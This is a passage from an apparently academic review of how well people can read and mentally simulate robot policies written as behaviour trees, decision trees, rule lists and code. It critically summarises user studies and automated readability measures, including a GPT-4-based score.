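*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sixty people could build behaviour trees for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. The participants were mainly engineering and computer science students or professional software developers. On five-point scales, they rated their familiarity with programming at 3.9 and with behaviour trees at 2.1, so most were new to the notation but not to programming.

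Each person had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: stacking cubes and putting one in a bowl, laying a table, and sorting rubbish. A good solution had about 15 nodes. People could drag nodes into place, run the tree in a simulator, and see which nodes had succeeded or failed. The full version of the interface also offered four kinds of help:

- A large language model turned a written description of the goal into conditions, and suggested preconditions that the planner had missed.
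- A planner worked backwards from the goal to build a tree of actions.
- Genetic programming repeatedly altered and recombined trees and kept the better ones.
- Bayesian optimization tuned the numbers in the tree, such as where to put an object.

The assistant displayed its best tree next to the person's own. The person could load and edit that tree, or send back a tree for the assistant to improve, with some nodes locked so that the assistant couldn't change them. Everyone used the full version, a version with no assistance, and one of four versions that each lacked one kind of help.

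The researchers scored each tree on how close the objects came to their goals, with deductions for large or deep trees, failed actions and unnecessary movement. They rescaled the scores so that a tree that does nothing gets 0 and the best tree any participant made gets 100. The usability questionnaire also had a maximum of 100.

| Version | Task score (standard deviation) | Usability (standard deviation) |
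|---|---|---|
| Full assistance | 91.1 (9.1) | 69.2 (16.8) |
| No Bayesian optimization | 90.4 (13.9) | 75.2 (19.2) |
| No genetic programming | 82.0 (19.4) | 69.3 (9.1) |
| No planner | 43.4 (22.0) | 51.5 (23.6) |
| No language model | 39.9 (27.9) | 51.8 (16.7) |
| No assistance | 30.2 (35.1) | 59.3 (21.8) |

The first three versions led to significantly higher scores than the last three (p < 0.001 for every comparison), and people also ranked them higher. The full version was significantly more usable than the one without assistance (p = 0.003). Styrud and colleagues do not report how many people completed each task. Because everyone had the same 15 minutes, the study can't show whether assistance saves time.

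The low scores without assistance indicate that building a behaviour tree is hard for a beginner, even one who can program. Participants found it difficult to understand how the trees work, and one took a while to understand fallback nodes. Scores rose by about 7 points from one task to the next, so an hour of practice helped. Participants who already knew behaviour trees also did better.

The high scores with assistance don't show that people understood the trees, because the planner usually solved most of the task and a person could load its tree without reading it. To measure what people added, Styrud and colleagues took the goal that each participant had set with the full version and let the assistant work on it alone for the remaining time. The assistant alone averaged 88.1, so human editing raised the score by about 3 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.8), while the assistance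 raised it by about 60.

The three-point figure may understate the human contribution, because the assistant was optimizing the same score the researchers used to judge the result. People matter more when the score leaves out something important, such as a cleaner's hand on the shelf, but these tasks had exact goals and no people in the scene. The person had also set the goal before the assistant started, a form of supervision the comparison doesn't measure.

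A few participants declined to load a suggested tree that already solved the task, saying they could do better, and then failed to find a solution of their own. Bad suggestions from the weaker versions also put people off. One participant wrote that after bad advice "you don't trust it again", and preferred fixing their own tree to repairing the assistant's. The versions without the planner or the language model scored slightly higher than no assistance on the task but lower on usability. Neither difference was significant, but poor help may annoy people more than no help.

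### Behaviour trees, state machines and code

Styrud and colleagues compared versions of a single behaviour-tree editor, so their results don't show whether people would have done better with a state machine or ordinary code. The survey contains only opinions on this. Several respondents thought behaviour trees had improved communication compared with the state machines in their other projects. One thought state machines were easier to understand, and another pointed out that stakeholders already knew them.

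The carmaker's team also found the behaviour tree easier to understand than its old system, which used state machines. But the old system's graphical display had fallen out of use, while the behaviour tree came with a working display and a visiting expert. The team might have been just as pleased with a good diagram of the state machine. The safety expert said it was harder to start programming with the behaviour tree.

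A controlled comparison would give non-programmers the same faulty policy, written as a behaviour tree, a state machine or a page of code. They would repair it without help from a planner. The experimenters would then run each repaired policy in other situations and count those in which the repair had caused new failures.

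## How the size of a policy limits mental simulation

One engineer in Ghzouli and colleagues' survey found large behaviour trees intimidating, and decision trees and rule lists can grow just as large. But people can often trace a policy that is far too large to understand as a whole.

### One decision and the whole tree

In a complete binary tree of depth d, every path from the top to an action has d tests. The whole tree has 2^d − 1 tests and 2^d actions, but each decision follows only one path.

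| Depth | Tests for one decision | Tests in the tree | Actions at the ends | Conditions on all the paths, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| 7 | 7 | 127 | 128 | 896 |

Suppose a person takes five seconds per test. At depth seven, tracing one decision takes 35 seconds and reading every test once takes over ten minutes. Following every path from the top takes about an hour and a quarter.

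To find out whether the robot ever delivers while a person is at the shelf, a supervisor has to find every leaf labeled DELIVER and check the conditions above it. A tree with 128 leaves could have dozens of DELIVER leaves.

Learned trees are rarely complete, so depth alone can be a misleading measure of how many tests a typical decision takes. A binary tree with eight leaves always has seven tests. If it is balanced, every decision takes three of them. If it is as lopsided as possible, the longest path takes all seven, but the average decision may take fewer than three. For example, the average is about two when each test settles half of the remaining cases.

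*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) recommends putting the most common cases and the most important information near the top of the tree. For a robot, these two goals can conflict. A hand on the shelf may be rare, but a supervisor shouldn't have to read six tests about parts to find out how the robot responds to it.

### Counting the steps in an answer

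In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested whether the number of steps in a calculation predicts how well people can carry it out. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. Each model produced a yes-or-no output from two to five numbers.

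For each model, people first worked out the answer for a given input. One of the numbers then changed slightly, and they said what the new answer would be (the "what if" question). The regression and the network came with a worksheet that had a blank for every multiplication. For the "what if" question, people could see their completed worksheet but had no blanks for redoing the calculation.

Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that guessing at random, or assuming that the answer stayed the same, would be right half the time. Their analysis included the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort.

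| Model | First answer correct | "What if" answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree was significantly better than the other two models on every measure. The regression and the network did not differ significantly on the first answer. On the "what if" question, people with the network did no better than chance (p = 0.78). That comparison favours the tree somewhat, because people could follow the tree again with the new number but had nowhere to redo the arithmetic for the other models.

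Slack and colleagues measured the work in each answer by counting the operations a computer performs. Each test in a tree takes three operations: reading a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. The leaf adds two more, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations. In their example, an answer five tests down takes 17 operations and one ten tests down takes 32. For trees, the count therefore depends only on the length of the path, however large the tree is.

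People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some took over 30 minutes to work through a neural network. Accuracy fell clearly with more operations only for the trees, although the paper's abstract describes the decline more generally. The regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of operations that didn't overlap with each other, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model.

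Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. They base this on the largest networks and say it needs further work. The 100-operation figure can't serve as a size limit for trees, because a path with 32 tests takes only 98 operations, but a complete tree of that depth has about 4.3 billion tests.

The tree data also lacks answers for two inputs from one dataset, because an error ended the survey early for anyone shown either of them. There should have been 32 tree inputs, eight for each of four datasets. If people had seen all 32 equally often and everyone had answered the missing two incorrectly, accuracy with trees would have been about 72%, still well above accuracy with the other models. The missing answers could have a larger effect on the measured decline in accuracy along longer paths if those two inputs had unusually long or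 short paths.

### Larger models take longer to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of decision sets, which are unordered sets of if-then rules. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines suited them, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact would affect the recommendation.

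The researchers recruited 900 people and analyzed data from 367, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. They told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed. The times below come only from correct answers, and each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| What increased | Extra time per unit | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, from 2 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds | Not significant |
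| Terms in each rule's output, from 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds | Not significant |
| New concepts, from 1 to 5 | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds | Not significant |
| Appearances of each input condition, from 2 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) | Not significant |

Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. After correction for multiple tests, more rules and longer outputs significantly increased time only in the medicine version. (The paper's text names the food version, but its p-values fit the medicine one.) New concepts significantly increased time in both versions.

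In a decision set, people have to search the rules for the one that applies, so total size slows them down even when the answer depends on a single rule. With a tree, people search less because they can follow the branches. Piltaver and colleagues compared the two effects in trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammal and fish. Sixty-nine people classified animals, and 52 of them went on to harder tasks.

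In 13 of 18 comparisons that kept the number of leaves and the number of branches at each test the same, people took significantly longer to classify an animal when the answer was deeper in the tree. Depth had no effect on accuracy, which averaged 97.6%. More leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently. The difference between the effects of depth and number of leaves was smaller in tasks that required people to examine more of the tree.

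The task most relevant to supervisors was to find an unusual property, such as the one that makes a flightless bird an exception among birds. People got 72.8% of these questions right, although the largest tree had only 11 leaves. Data-mining experts scored 89% and students 64%, whereas in classification the experts were almost perfect and the students only slightly worse. This kind of question is also less familiar, so the tree's size may not explain all of the difficulty. Still, someone who classifies accurately with a small tree may miss an exception in it.

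People's ratings of how hard a tree was to understand followed the size of the whole tree. Across 11 trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with the depth. These ratings may therefore be a poor way to learn how long a single decision will take people.

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, studied explanations closer to a robot policy. Twenty-five people read logical explanations of when an agent takes a particular action, such as merging left on a highway, and judged whether it would take that action in a given scene. Other questions involved sorting emergency patients and playing a hand game. Some of the agents behaved sensibly and others didn't, so people couldn't rely on common sense.

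The size of the formula affected the time people took (p < 0.001) but not their accuracy (p = 0.946), which averaged 92.6%. The subject matter affected both time and accuracy. People were less accurate with formulas that negated whole groups of conditions (p = 0.046), and 23 of the 25 participants said that "none of" was particularly hard. Piltaver and colleagues similarly found that negating a statement had a greater effect than making the tree larger.

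### Why accuracy seems to hold up

The simplest explanation for these results is that people slow down to avoid mistakes. Participants had the rules in front of them and could take as long as they liked. Lage and colleagues similarly think that their instructions pushed the effects into response time. A supervisor who has only five seconds can't slow down, so a policy that takes ten seconds longer to read may cause more errors at work even if it doesn't in a survey.

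The researchers also left out the largest models for practical reasons. Booth and colleagues dropped two kinds of formula because pilot participants were unwilling to engage with formulas that long. Slack and colleagues planned a dataset with ten input numbers but stopped at five after seeing how long the pilot took. Piltaver and colleagues limited the size of their trees to keep the text readable. It isn't surprising that accuracy rarely depends on size in studies that use only manageable models. Siu and colleagues' null result for logic formulas also came from a narrow range of sizes.

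Larger differences in size might well produce more errors. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people simulated longer explanations less accurately. Slack and colleagues' results for trees suggest the same effect.

### A short rule list can be harder than a longer tree

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two approximations of a model that predicts diabetes risk: a decision tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and a much shorter rule list. The students answered questions about the tree at least as accurately as questions about the list, and the overall difference was significant (p = 0.02).

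Participants had the most trouble with the rule list when they had to work out which lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only the first three lines mattered, and 65% of participants got this right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

This is probably because the list leaves some conditions unwritten. To apply the sixth rule, for example, the reader has to check that none of the first five applies. The tree is longer partly because it writes those conditions out along each path. A rule list can therefore be shorter than a tree and still require more reasoning. However, this result comes from only one tree and one list, and the researchers had to adapt the questions to each.

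Another comparison, between a 15-node tree for cart-pole and a decision set, found no significant difference. On each of the three questions, a majority of participants answered correctly. Two of the questions were about the whole policy, such as whether its choice of action depends on the cart's position. These are easier than they sound because a person can often look for the word "position" in the policy's tests. Checking for an unsafe combination of conditions takes much more reading.

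Tables may be a better format than either trees or lists. Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and rules for judging credit applications in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Booth and colleagues, the 51 non-expert participants did best with tables on accuracy, speed and confidence combined. Each case matched exactly one row in the study's tables, so readers didn't have to work out whether an earlier row took precedence. But a complete table for a robot with 13 yes-or-no values, like the cooking agent that people edited in Overcooked, would need 2^13 = 8,192 rows unless some were combined.

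### Seven items in the head and a tree on the page

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a chunk made of smaller pieces. Lage and colleagues give the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

Miller's limit doesn't imply that a readable tree should have at most seven tests or seven levels. Someone who traces a tree on a screen has to remember where they are and the value they are comparing, but they can forget each test once they have passed it, so the eighth test needs no more memory than the second. Lage and colleagues' participants used sets of ten rules without a significant loss of accuracy, which also suggests that accuracy doesn't drop sharply at seven.

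The limit matters more when the policy is out of sight, as it would be for a driver with two seconds to react. It can also matter with the policy in view if people have to carry information from one part to another, for example to remember which earlier rules failed, compare two distant branches, or keep track of several future moves.

The number of items a policy takes up in memory also depends on the reader. A new worker may hold "carrying a part", "person 0.8 metres away" and "five parts left" as three facts, while an experienced one sees a single familiar situation. Piltaver and colleagues' experts may have had this advantage, although they could also have already been better at reasoning. A designer therefore can't turn Miller's limit of seven items into a maximum tree size without knowing what the readers treat as one item.

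### What robots add

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, which produce one answer for one input. The studies by Booth and colleagues and by Bastani and colleagues included agents that act, but participants were not asked to follow an agent's behaviour over many steps. A robot chooses actions repeatedly, and each action changes the state in which it chooses the next.

Small error rates add up quickly. A person who traces each decision with 97.6% accuracy, as in the animal classification task, has about a 62% chance (0.976^20) of getting 20 decisions in a row right, assuming the errors are independent. Tracing all 20 would take about six minutes at that task's average of 17.8 seconds per question, while a robot can make 20 decisions in a second or two.

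When the state changes only slightly, a person can skip some of the work because most tests still give the same answer. Slack and colleagues found that people spent much less time on the "what if" question than on the first one. But of the 717 people who answered the first question about the tree correctly, 123 (17%) got the "what if" question wrong.

Predicting several moves ahead also requires knowledge that isn't in the policy. The fetching robot's tree shows that it will deliver a part when nobody is near the shelf, but not how long the trip will take or whether someone will walk up to the shelf in the meantime. A person who reads every branch correctly could therefore still be wrong about where the robot will be in ten seconds.

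When a policy's actions are continuous, a person simulating it also has to do arithmetic, which the length of a path through the tree doesn't measure. In Paleja and colleagues' driving tree, a person made two comparisons and then had to work out two formulas. Rounding an output from 0.48 to 0.5 hardly matters for one action, but over many actions it can shift the calculated position slightly, and if the shift crosses a threshold, the person will follow the wrong branch.

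### Policies with memory

Some robots can't choose well from their current sensor readings alone. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees*, give the example of a mouse in a maze that can sense only which directions are open. Several places look identical to it, so it needs some memory of what has happened. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of a task in which the agent can't see the full state.)

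The mouse's policy has two modes. In the first, it goes up to the top corridor and then left until it reaches a place it can recognize. In the second, it heads for the target. When it senses one particular pattern of open directions, it goes left in the first mode and right in the second, so someone who knows what the mouse senses but not its mode can't tell which way it will go.

The usual way to write such a policy is to give each mode two tables, one for choosing the action and another for choosing the next mode. Azeem and colleagues turn both tables into decision trees. A person traces a step as follows:

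1. Start with the current mode and use its action tree to find the action.
2. Note what the robot senses after taking that action.
3. Use the mode's other tree to find the next mode.
4. Repeat with the trees for that mode.

Converting the tables to trees doesn't change the robot's behaviour. On one set of test problems, it made the rules for changing mode 13.5 times smaller on average and the rules for choosing actions 1.7 times smaller. On another set, they were 5.5 and 1.7 times smaller. These figures compare the number of rows in the tables with the number of nodes in the trees. In the maze example, a row contains seven values and a test in the tree contains only one, so the reduction in reading could be even larger.

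Azeem and colleagues use size as a stand-in for explainability and support this with case studies, but they report no test with readers. Their maze trees do make it easy to see that information about whether the mouse can go up has no effect on its decisions, since none of the trees tests for it.

Even with smaller trees, people need to know which mode the robot is in. Suppose the fetching robot becomes cautious after someone comes within half a metre of it, and then keeps two metres away from people until its next delivery. A worker who arrives later sees a robot that looks normal but won't approach a shelf that seems clear. Even if she knows the trees by heart, she may use the wrong one, and one mistake about the mode can make all her later predictions wrong. A light that shows the current mode would probably help her more than removing a few tests from the trees.

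### No tested size limit

None of these experiments gives a size above which people can no longer simulate a robot's policy. Researchers who cap the depth of their trees may have good reasons, but they can't base the specific limit on these experiments.

There may be no single size beyond which people can't mentally simulate a policy. A tree with 127 tests could be small enough for a technician who has a minute to find out why the robot stopped. The same tree would be useless to someone standing in the robot's way, and checking all of it for unsafe branches might take an afternoon. A size limit would have to specify the question the reader needs to answer, the time available and the reader's experience.

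### Making a large policy easier to follow

The safest way to shrink a tree is to remove parts that never affect the robot's behaviour, such as a test whose branches both end in WAIT, or a branch that no state reaches. Paleja and colleagues removed unreachable branches to reduce trees with 256 leaves to two or three leaves. A person then has less to read and loses no information about what the robot does.

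Other pruning changes what the robot does. Suppose that in only 1% of states the fetching robot is carrying a part while somebody is near the shelf. Removing the test for people would cut the tree from three tests to two and leave the robot's choice unchanged in 99% of states, but it would remove the only safety rule. Engineers who prune by frequency alone will tend to delete the rules for rare cases that a supervisor most needs to know about.

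In a study by Piltaver and colleagues, over 90% of participants found a decision tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. This supports pruning for readability, but the researchers asked only which tree was easier to understand. People might not notice that a smaller tree lacks an important case.

Hierarchy divides a policy into parts that people can read separately, but this doesn't by itself reduce how much a safety checker has to read. A complete tree of depth seven, which has 127 tests, could become a main tree of depth three with eight subtrees of depth four. The main tree has 7 tests and each subtree has 15, so the total is still 7 + 8 × 15 = 127. If the policy needs only two different subtrees and reuses them, the checker has to read only 7 + 2 × 15 = 37 tests.

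Dividing a policy into subtrees could help someone interested in only one part, even if the whole policy gets no smaller. A worker who wants to know how the robot behaves near people can read that subtree and ignore the ones about fetching. Luo and Liu found that people understood complex tasks better in hierarchical form, which is encouraging, though their participants read logic specifications rather than policies.

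Named sub-rules are a smaller version of the same idea. An engineer might define "shelf clear" once and use the name wherever the policy needs it. Lage and colleagues expected this to speed people up, but people took about 13 seconds longer in the medicine version and 8 seconds longer in the food version than when the full condition was repeated each time. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help.

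The experiment was a hard test for named rules because each question was about a different alien, so people had little chance to get used to the names, and they had to use every definition to answer. Someone who works with the same robot every day would soon learn what "shelf clear" means. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

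Familiar names can mislead people who stop checking the definitions. If "shelf clear" means only that nobody is within a metre of the shelf, it is still true when someone 1.1 metres away is running towards it. A worker who remembers only the name could easily expect the robot to wait.

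## Estimating readability without human participants

Most user studies test only a handful of policies, but engineers can produce thousands. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000. If ten people each traced five decisions per policy, at 20 seconds per decision, the tracing alone would take about 11,000 hours. Suitable readers are also hard to find. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) points out that people who judge a policy written as a program need to understand both programming and the task.

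Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a policy's readability by computer. Many count the nodes in a decision tree, although a single decision uses only one path through the tree. Others compare how quickly software can run or verify decision trees and neural networks. Kohler and colleagues object that these comparisons often use different software for each kind of policy, so the speed differences partly reflect the software.

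### Rewriting every policy as plain code

Their own method gives all policies the same form before measuring them:

1. Distil a trained network into simpler policies of several kinds.
2. Rewrite each one as a Python program that carries out its operations one at a time, without loops or operations on whole arrays. They call this unfolding.
3. Run the programs on the same processors and record the average time per decision.
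4. Record the size of each program in bytes.

The time per decision is a proxy for the work of calculating one action, and the policy's size is a proxy for the work of reading all of it. These two kinds of work correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

Unfolding matters because a short command can run a lot of calculation. A line such as `policy.predict(s)` looks the same whether the policy has ten numbers or ten thousand. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies without unfolding them, large and small policies of the same kind got almost the same scores.

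### One decision in Mountain Car

Kohler and colleagues illustrate unfolding with a policy for Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The state has two values, the car's position x and its velocity v. The policy calculates a score for each of three actions and picks the highest:

- action 0 (push left): 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
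- action 1 (don't push): −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- action 2 (push right): −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Suppose the car is at −0.5 and moving right at 0.02. The scores are then:

- action 0: −0.4845 − 0.6166 + 0.575 ≈ −0.526
- action 1: 0.1025 + 0.4518 − 0.63 ≈ −0.076
- action 2: 0.3815 + 0.1647 + 0.054 ≈ 0.600

The policy pushes right. Getting there takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons to find the highest score.

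An invented tree of depth two for the same task needs much less work:

```
Is the car moving right?
  yes:  Is its position above 0.3?
          yes:  DON'T PUSH
          no:   PUSH RIGHT
  no:   Is its position below −1?
          yes:  PUSH RIGHT
          no:   PUSH LEFT
```

In the same state, the car is moving right and its position is below 0.3, so this policy also pushes right. A reader makes two comparisons and does no arithmetic.

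Python takes roughly as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, so the tree should run several times faster. The difference for a person is probably larger. Most people can see at once that −0.5 is below 0.3, but need a while to multiply 22.592 by 0.02.

However, the two policies each take ten lines of Python when written in the same plain style. A complete tree of depth seven would take 382 lines, so the three-score policy would be shorter to read even though it is slower to calculate.

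The scores also depend on how someone writes the policy down. Subtracting the formula for action 0 from the other two gives:

- action 1: −1.174x + 53.422v − 1.205
- action 2: −1.732x + 39.067v − 0.521

The car pushes left if neither result is above zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher result. This version uses four multiplications and four additions or subtractions instead of six of each, so it would get better scores even though the car chooses the same actions.

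### What the 40,000 policies showed

Kohler and colleagues distilled 15 types of policy for 16 simulated tasks: eight classic control problems such as balancing a pole, four simulated robots and four Atari video games. One type was linear, like the Mountain Car policy, and the others were ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks of various sizes. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of several values at each branch. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control and only about 400 were for the Atari games, so the evidence is most limited for the games, which include the tasks with the most state values.

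On the classic control problems, trees had shorter decision times than networks. However, a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A designer who wants a readable policy therefore has to decide whether people will mainly look up single actions or read the whole policy.

To compare readability with reward, Kohler and colleagues reran the best-scoring policy of each type in 100 new episodes. No type gave the best balance of the two in every task. With either readability score, a network gave the best balance for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong.

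In the landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, only policies that were simple enough solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity may help policies cope with new situations. But trees also tended to earn more reward than other types of policy in the Atari games, so the Pong result may only reflect that the game suits trees.

They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the readability scores from facts about each task. The number of values in the state was the most important predictor of both scores, accounting for about 81% of the total importance for decision time and 36% for size. The second most important predictor of size, at 17%, was how far the original network's reward exceeded the level that counts as solving the task.

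Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A linear policy that scores every action needs one multiplication for each combination of state value and action, which is six in Mountain Car but 180 × 18 = 3,240 in the submarine game Seaquest. The number of tests on a path through a tree doesn't have to grow this way. There were also only 16 tasks, so the number of state values may have mattered to the forest's predictions partly because it helped distinguish the tasks.

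None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that readable policies are hard to find when the state has many values. That may well be true, but the small networks failed too, so the failure isn't specific to trees. A larger tree or a different training method might succeed. Seaquest also has 18 actions, while the other three games have at most six, so the number of state values may not be what made it hard.

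### Whether the scores measure readability

Kohler and colleagues say that their scores lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. No people read any of the 40,000 policies, so the agreement is with earlier findings about broad types of model. In those earlier studies, which mostly concerned classification, people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The decision times also rank trees as more readable than networks.

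The sizes sometimes rank networks ahead of trees instead. Kohler and colleagues count this as support too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree. If either order confirms the method, the comparison is weak evidence for it. Lipton also made his argument without measuring how well readers understood either one.

A further check compared the scores with how long software took to prove properties of a policy, such as that a lander close to the ground never pushes downwards. Networks with worse readability scores took longer to verify. This is unsurprising, because a network with more calculations takes longer both to run and to verify. The check covered only networks and involved no readers.

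The best support for using decision time to estimate readability comes from an experiment by Slack and colleagues, which Kohler and colleagues don't discuss. People in the experiment took longer over answers that needed more operations, and decision time in unfolded code is close to a count of operations. Decision time may therefore predict how long people take to trace an action, though its link with their accuracy is less clear.

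Several things that affect human readers have no effect on the scores, or push them the wrong way:

- Names. Kohler and colleagues' program calls the position `s[0]` and the velocity `s[1]`. Writing `position` and `velocity` instead would help most readers, but would add 24 bytes and so make the size score worse.
- Layout. The four formats in Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study would all unfold into the same program and get the same scores, although people's predictions differed between them.
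- Wording. A computer handles "none of these conditions" as easily as "all of these conditions", but Booth and colleagues' participants did not.
- Prior knowledge. A driver can guess what a sensible driving policy does before reading it, and might misread an unusual one for the same reason. The processor takes the same time over both.

The missing test would not be expensive. An experimenter could choose 30 of the unfolded policies, spread across the range of both scores, and ask people to trace some actions and answer questions about the whole policy. If decision time predicted tracing time, and size predicted success at finding an unsafe rule, engineers could use the scores with some confidence. For now, the scores are most useful for comparing policies of the same type with the same variable names, which avoids many of these problems.

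### Two small studies with people

Two later papers say they follow a protocol from Kohler and colleagues in which people work out a policy's action, which is an ordinary tracing task. The attribution is odd, because Kohler and colleagues designed their method to avoid using people.

The earlier study, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. SILVER measures how much each state value contributes to a network's choices and fits a simpler model to states where the choice is close. Participants received a single decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, worked out its action in four states, and rated their trust in it.

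Qian and Zhao describe measuring accuracy, response time and trust, but the main text gives no results for any of them. It also describes no control condition, such as tracing a network or predicting without the tree, so there is no baseline for judging whether the tree improved understanding. The abstract nevertheless credits the method with "substantially improving transparency and human understanding of agent behavior".

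The tree was also an unusual thing to understand. A neural network had turned the game's images into 16 numbers, and nobody knows what each number means. One path runs as follows:

1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608.
4. Take action 7.

Anyone who can compare numbers can trace this path correctly without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is running from a ghost. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have lost their meaning and that one tree in one game is a narrow test.

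In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) replaced this method with one that fits the tree to all the states the network visits, and tested 50 people. The design was otherwise much the same, with one Ms. Pac-Man tree, four questions, a trust rating and no control condition. They chart the answers to each question but don't state what share was correct. They also planned to show people clips of the original policy and the simpler one, which would have given the trust ratings a comparison, but in describing the experiment they mention ratings only for the tree.

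It's unclear which tree these participants read. The paper's worked example for its Ms. Pac-Man tree begins with feature 13 and compares values with thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. The four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features on the path from the earlier study, and nearly all the values are in the hundreds or thousands. The values in the second question, 6,187.522, 765.015 and 6,892.513, lead down that path to action 7. If participants did read the earlier tree, which came from just 36 selected states, the study doesn't test the new method.

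Even if people read the new tree, they may have found it easy to follow only because the paper shows it cut to three levels for legibility. The reported rewards come from the full tree, which is much longer.

The rewards do show a trade-off between performance and meaningful inputs that time and size scores can't capture. In Ms. Pac-Man, the full trees earned almost exactly as much as two of the three original networks, but they tested features without any meaning. In the spacecraft landing task, the trees tested physical quantities such as vertical speed, and they earned between 46% and 82% of the networks' reward. The tasks differ in other ways, so meaningful inputs may not have caused the loss. A computer would take the same time to check "feature 13 is at most 0.81" as "vertical speed is at most −0.05", but a supervisor could learn something about the situation only from the second test.

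### A language model as the reader

Bashir and colleagues use language models in place of human readers. Their score, called LINT, tests whether a plain-language explanation contains enough information to rebuild the policy:

1. One copy of GPT-4 reads the program and explains it without programming jargon or a line-by-line account.
2. Another copy checks the explanation for jargon, and the process starts again if it finds any.
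3. A further copy reads only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program.
4. Software compares the behaviour of the rebuilt program with that of the original.

For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

where π is an original program, π′ is the rebuilt one, and B measures how similarly they behave, usually from 0 to 1. GPT-4 gets five attempts at rebuilding each program, and only the best one counts.

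To test the score, Bashir and colleagues made programs harder to read without changing what they do. They started with ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting and compared them with programs that did the same jobs but had won a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs and none of the contest entries.

These programs also show that size can be a misleading measure of readability. In one example, the ordinary version takes 13 lines and the contest entry four. Hardly anyone could read the contest entry, but a score based on bytes would rate it as more readable than the ordinary version.

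They then tested 20 machine-written policies for a simple strategy game, adding useless lines to make the policies harder to follow. The table gives the share of states in which the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original, and the share of matches that ended in the same result. The last row compares each original with another policy picked at random from the 20.

| Policy | Same action | Same match result |
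|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| 10 useless lines added | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| 23 useless lines added | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Another policy from the set | 0.733 | 0.615 |

The score fell as the policies became more cluttered, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt policies were no closer to the originals than a random policy for the same map. They agreed with the originals on 73% of actions, which is typical for two different policies on this map. Many of the actions in a match are workers collecting resources, which most policies handle similarly.

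Counting bytes would also have ranked these three versions correctly, because each has more lines than the one before. The C programs are better evidence that the language model adds something to a byte count, but they are an extreme case, since the programmers were competing to make them unreadable. A harder test would use policies of similar length, some of which human readers find clearer than others.

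A high score can also hide a misunderstanding. One original policy gives worker training priority over everything else. The rebuilt version lost that priority but behaved identically in the test matches, because at the start of a game the player can't yet afford or produce anything else. On a map where the player starts with more resources, the two might act differently. In a robot's policy, a difference that rarely shows could be a missing safety rule.

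Bashir and colleagues did not test human readers and say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They warn that GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, so a policy that scores well with GPT-4 may still be unclear to its intended readers. They also advise against training policies to maximize the score, because this could encourage explanations that encode the program in a form no person would understand.

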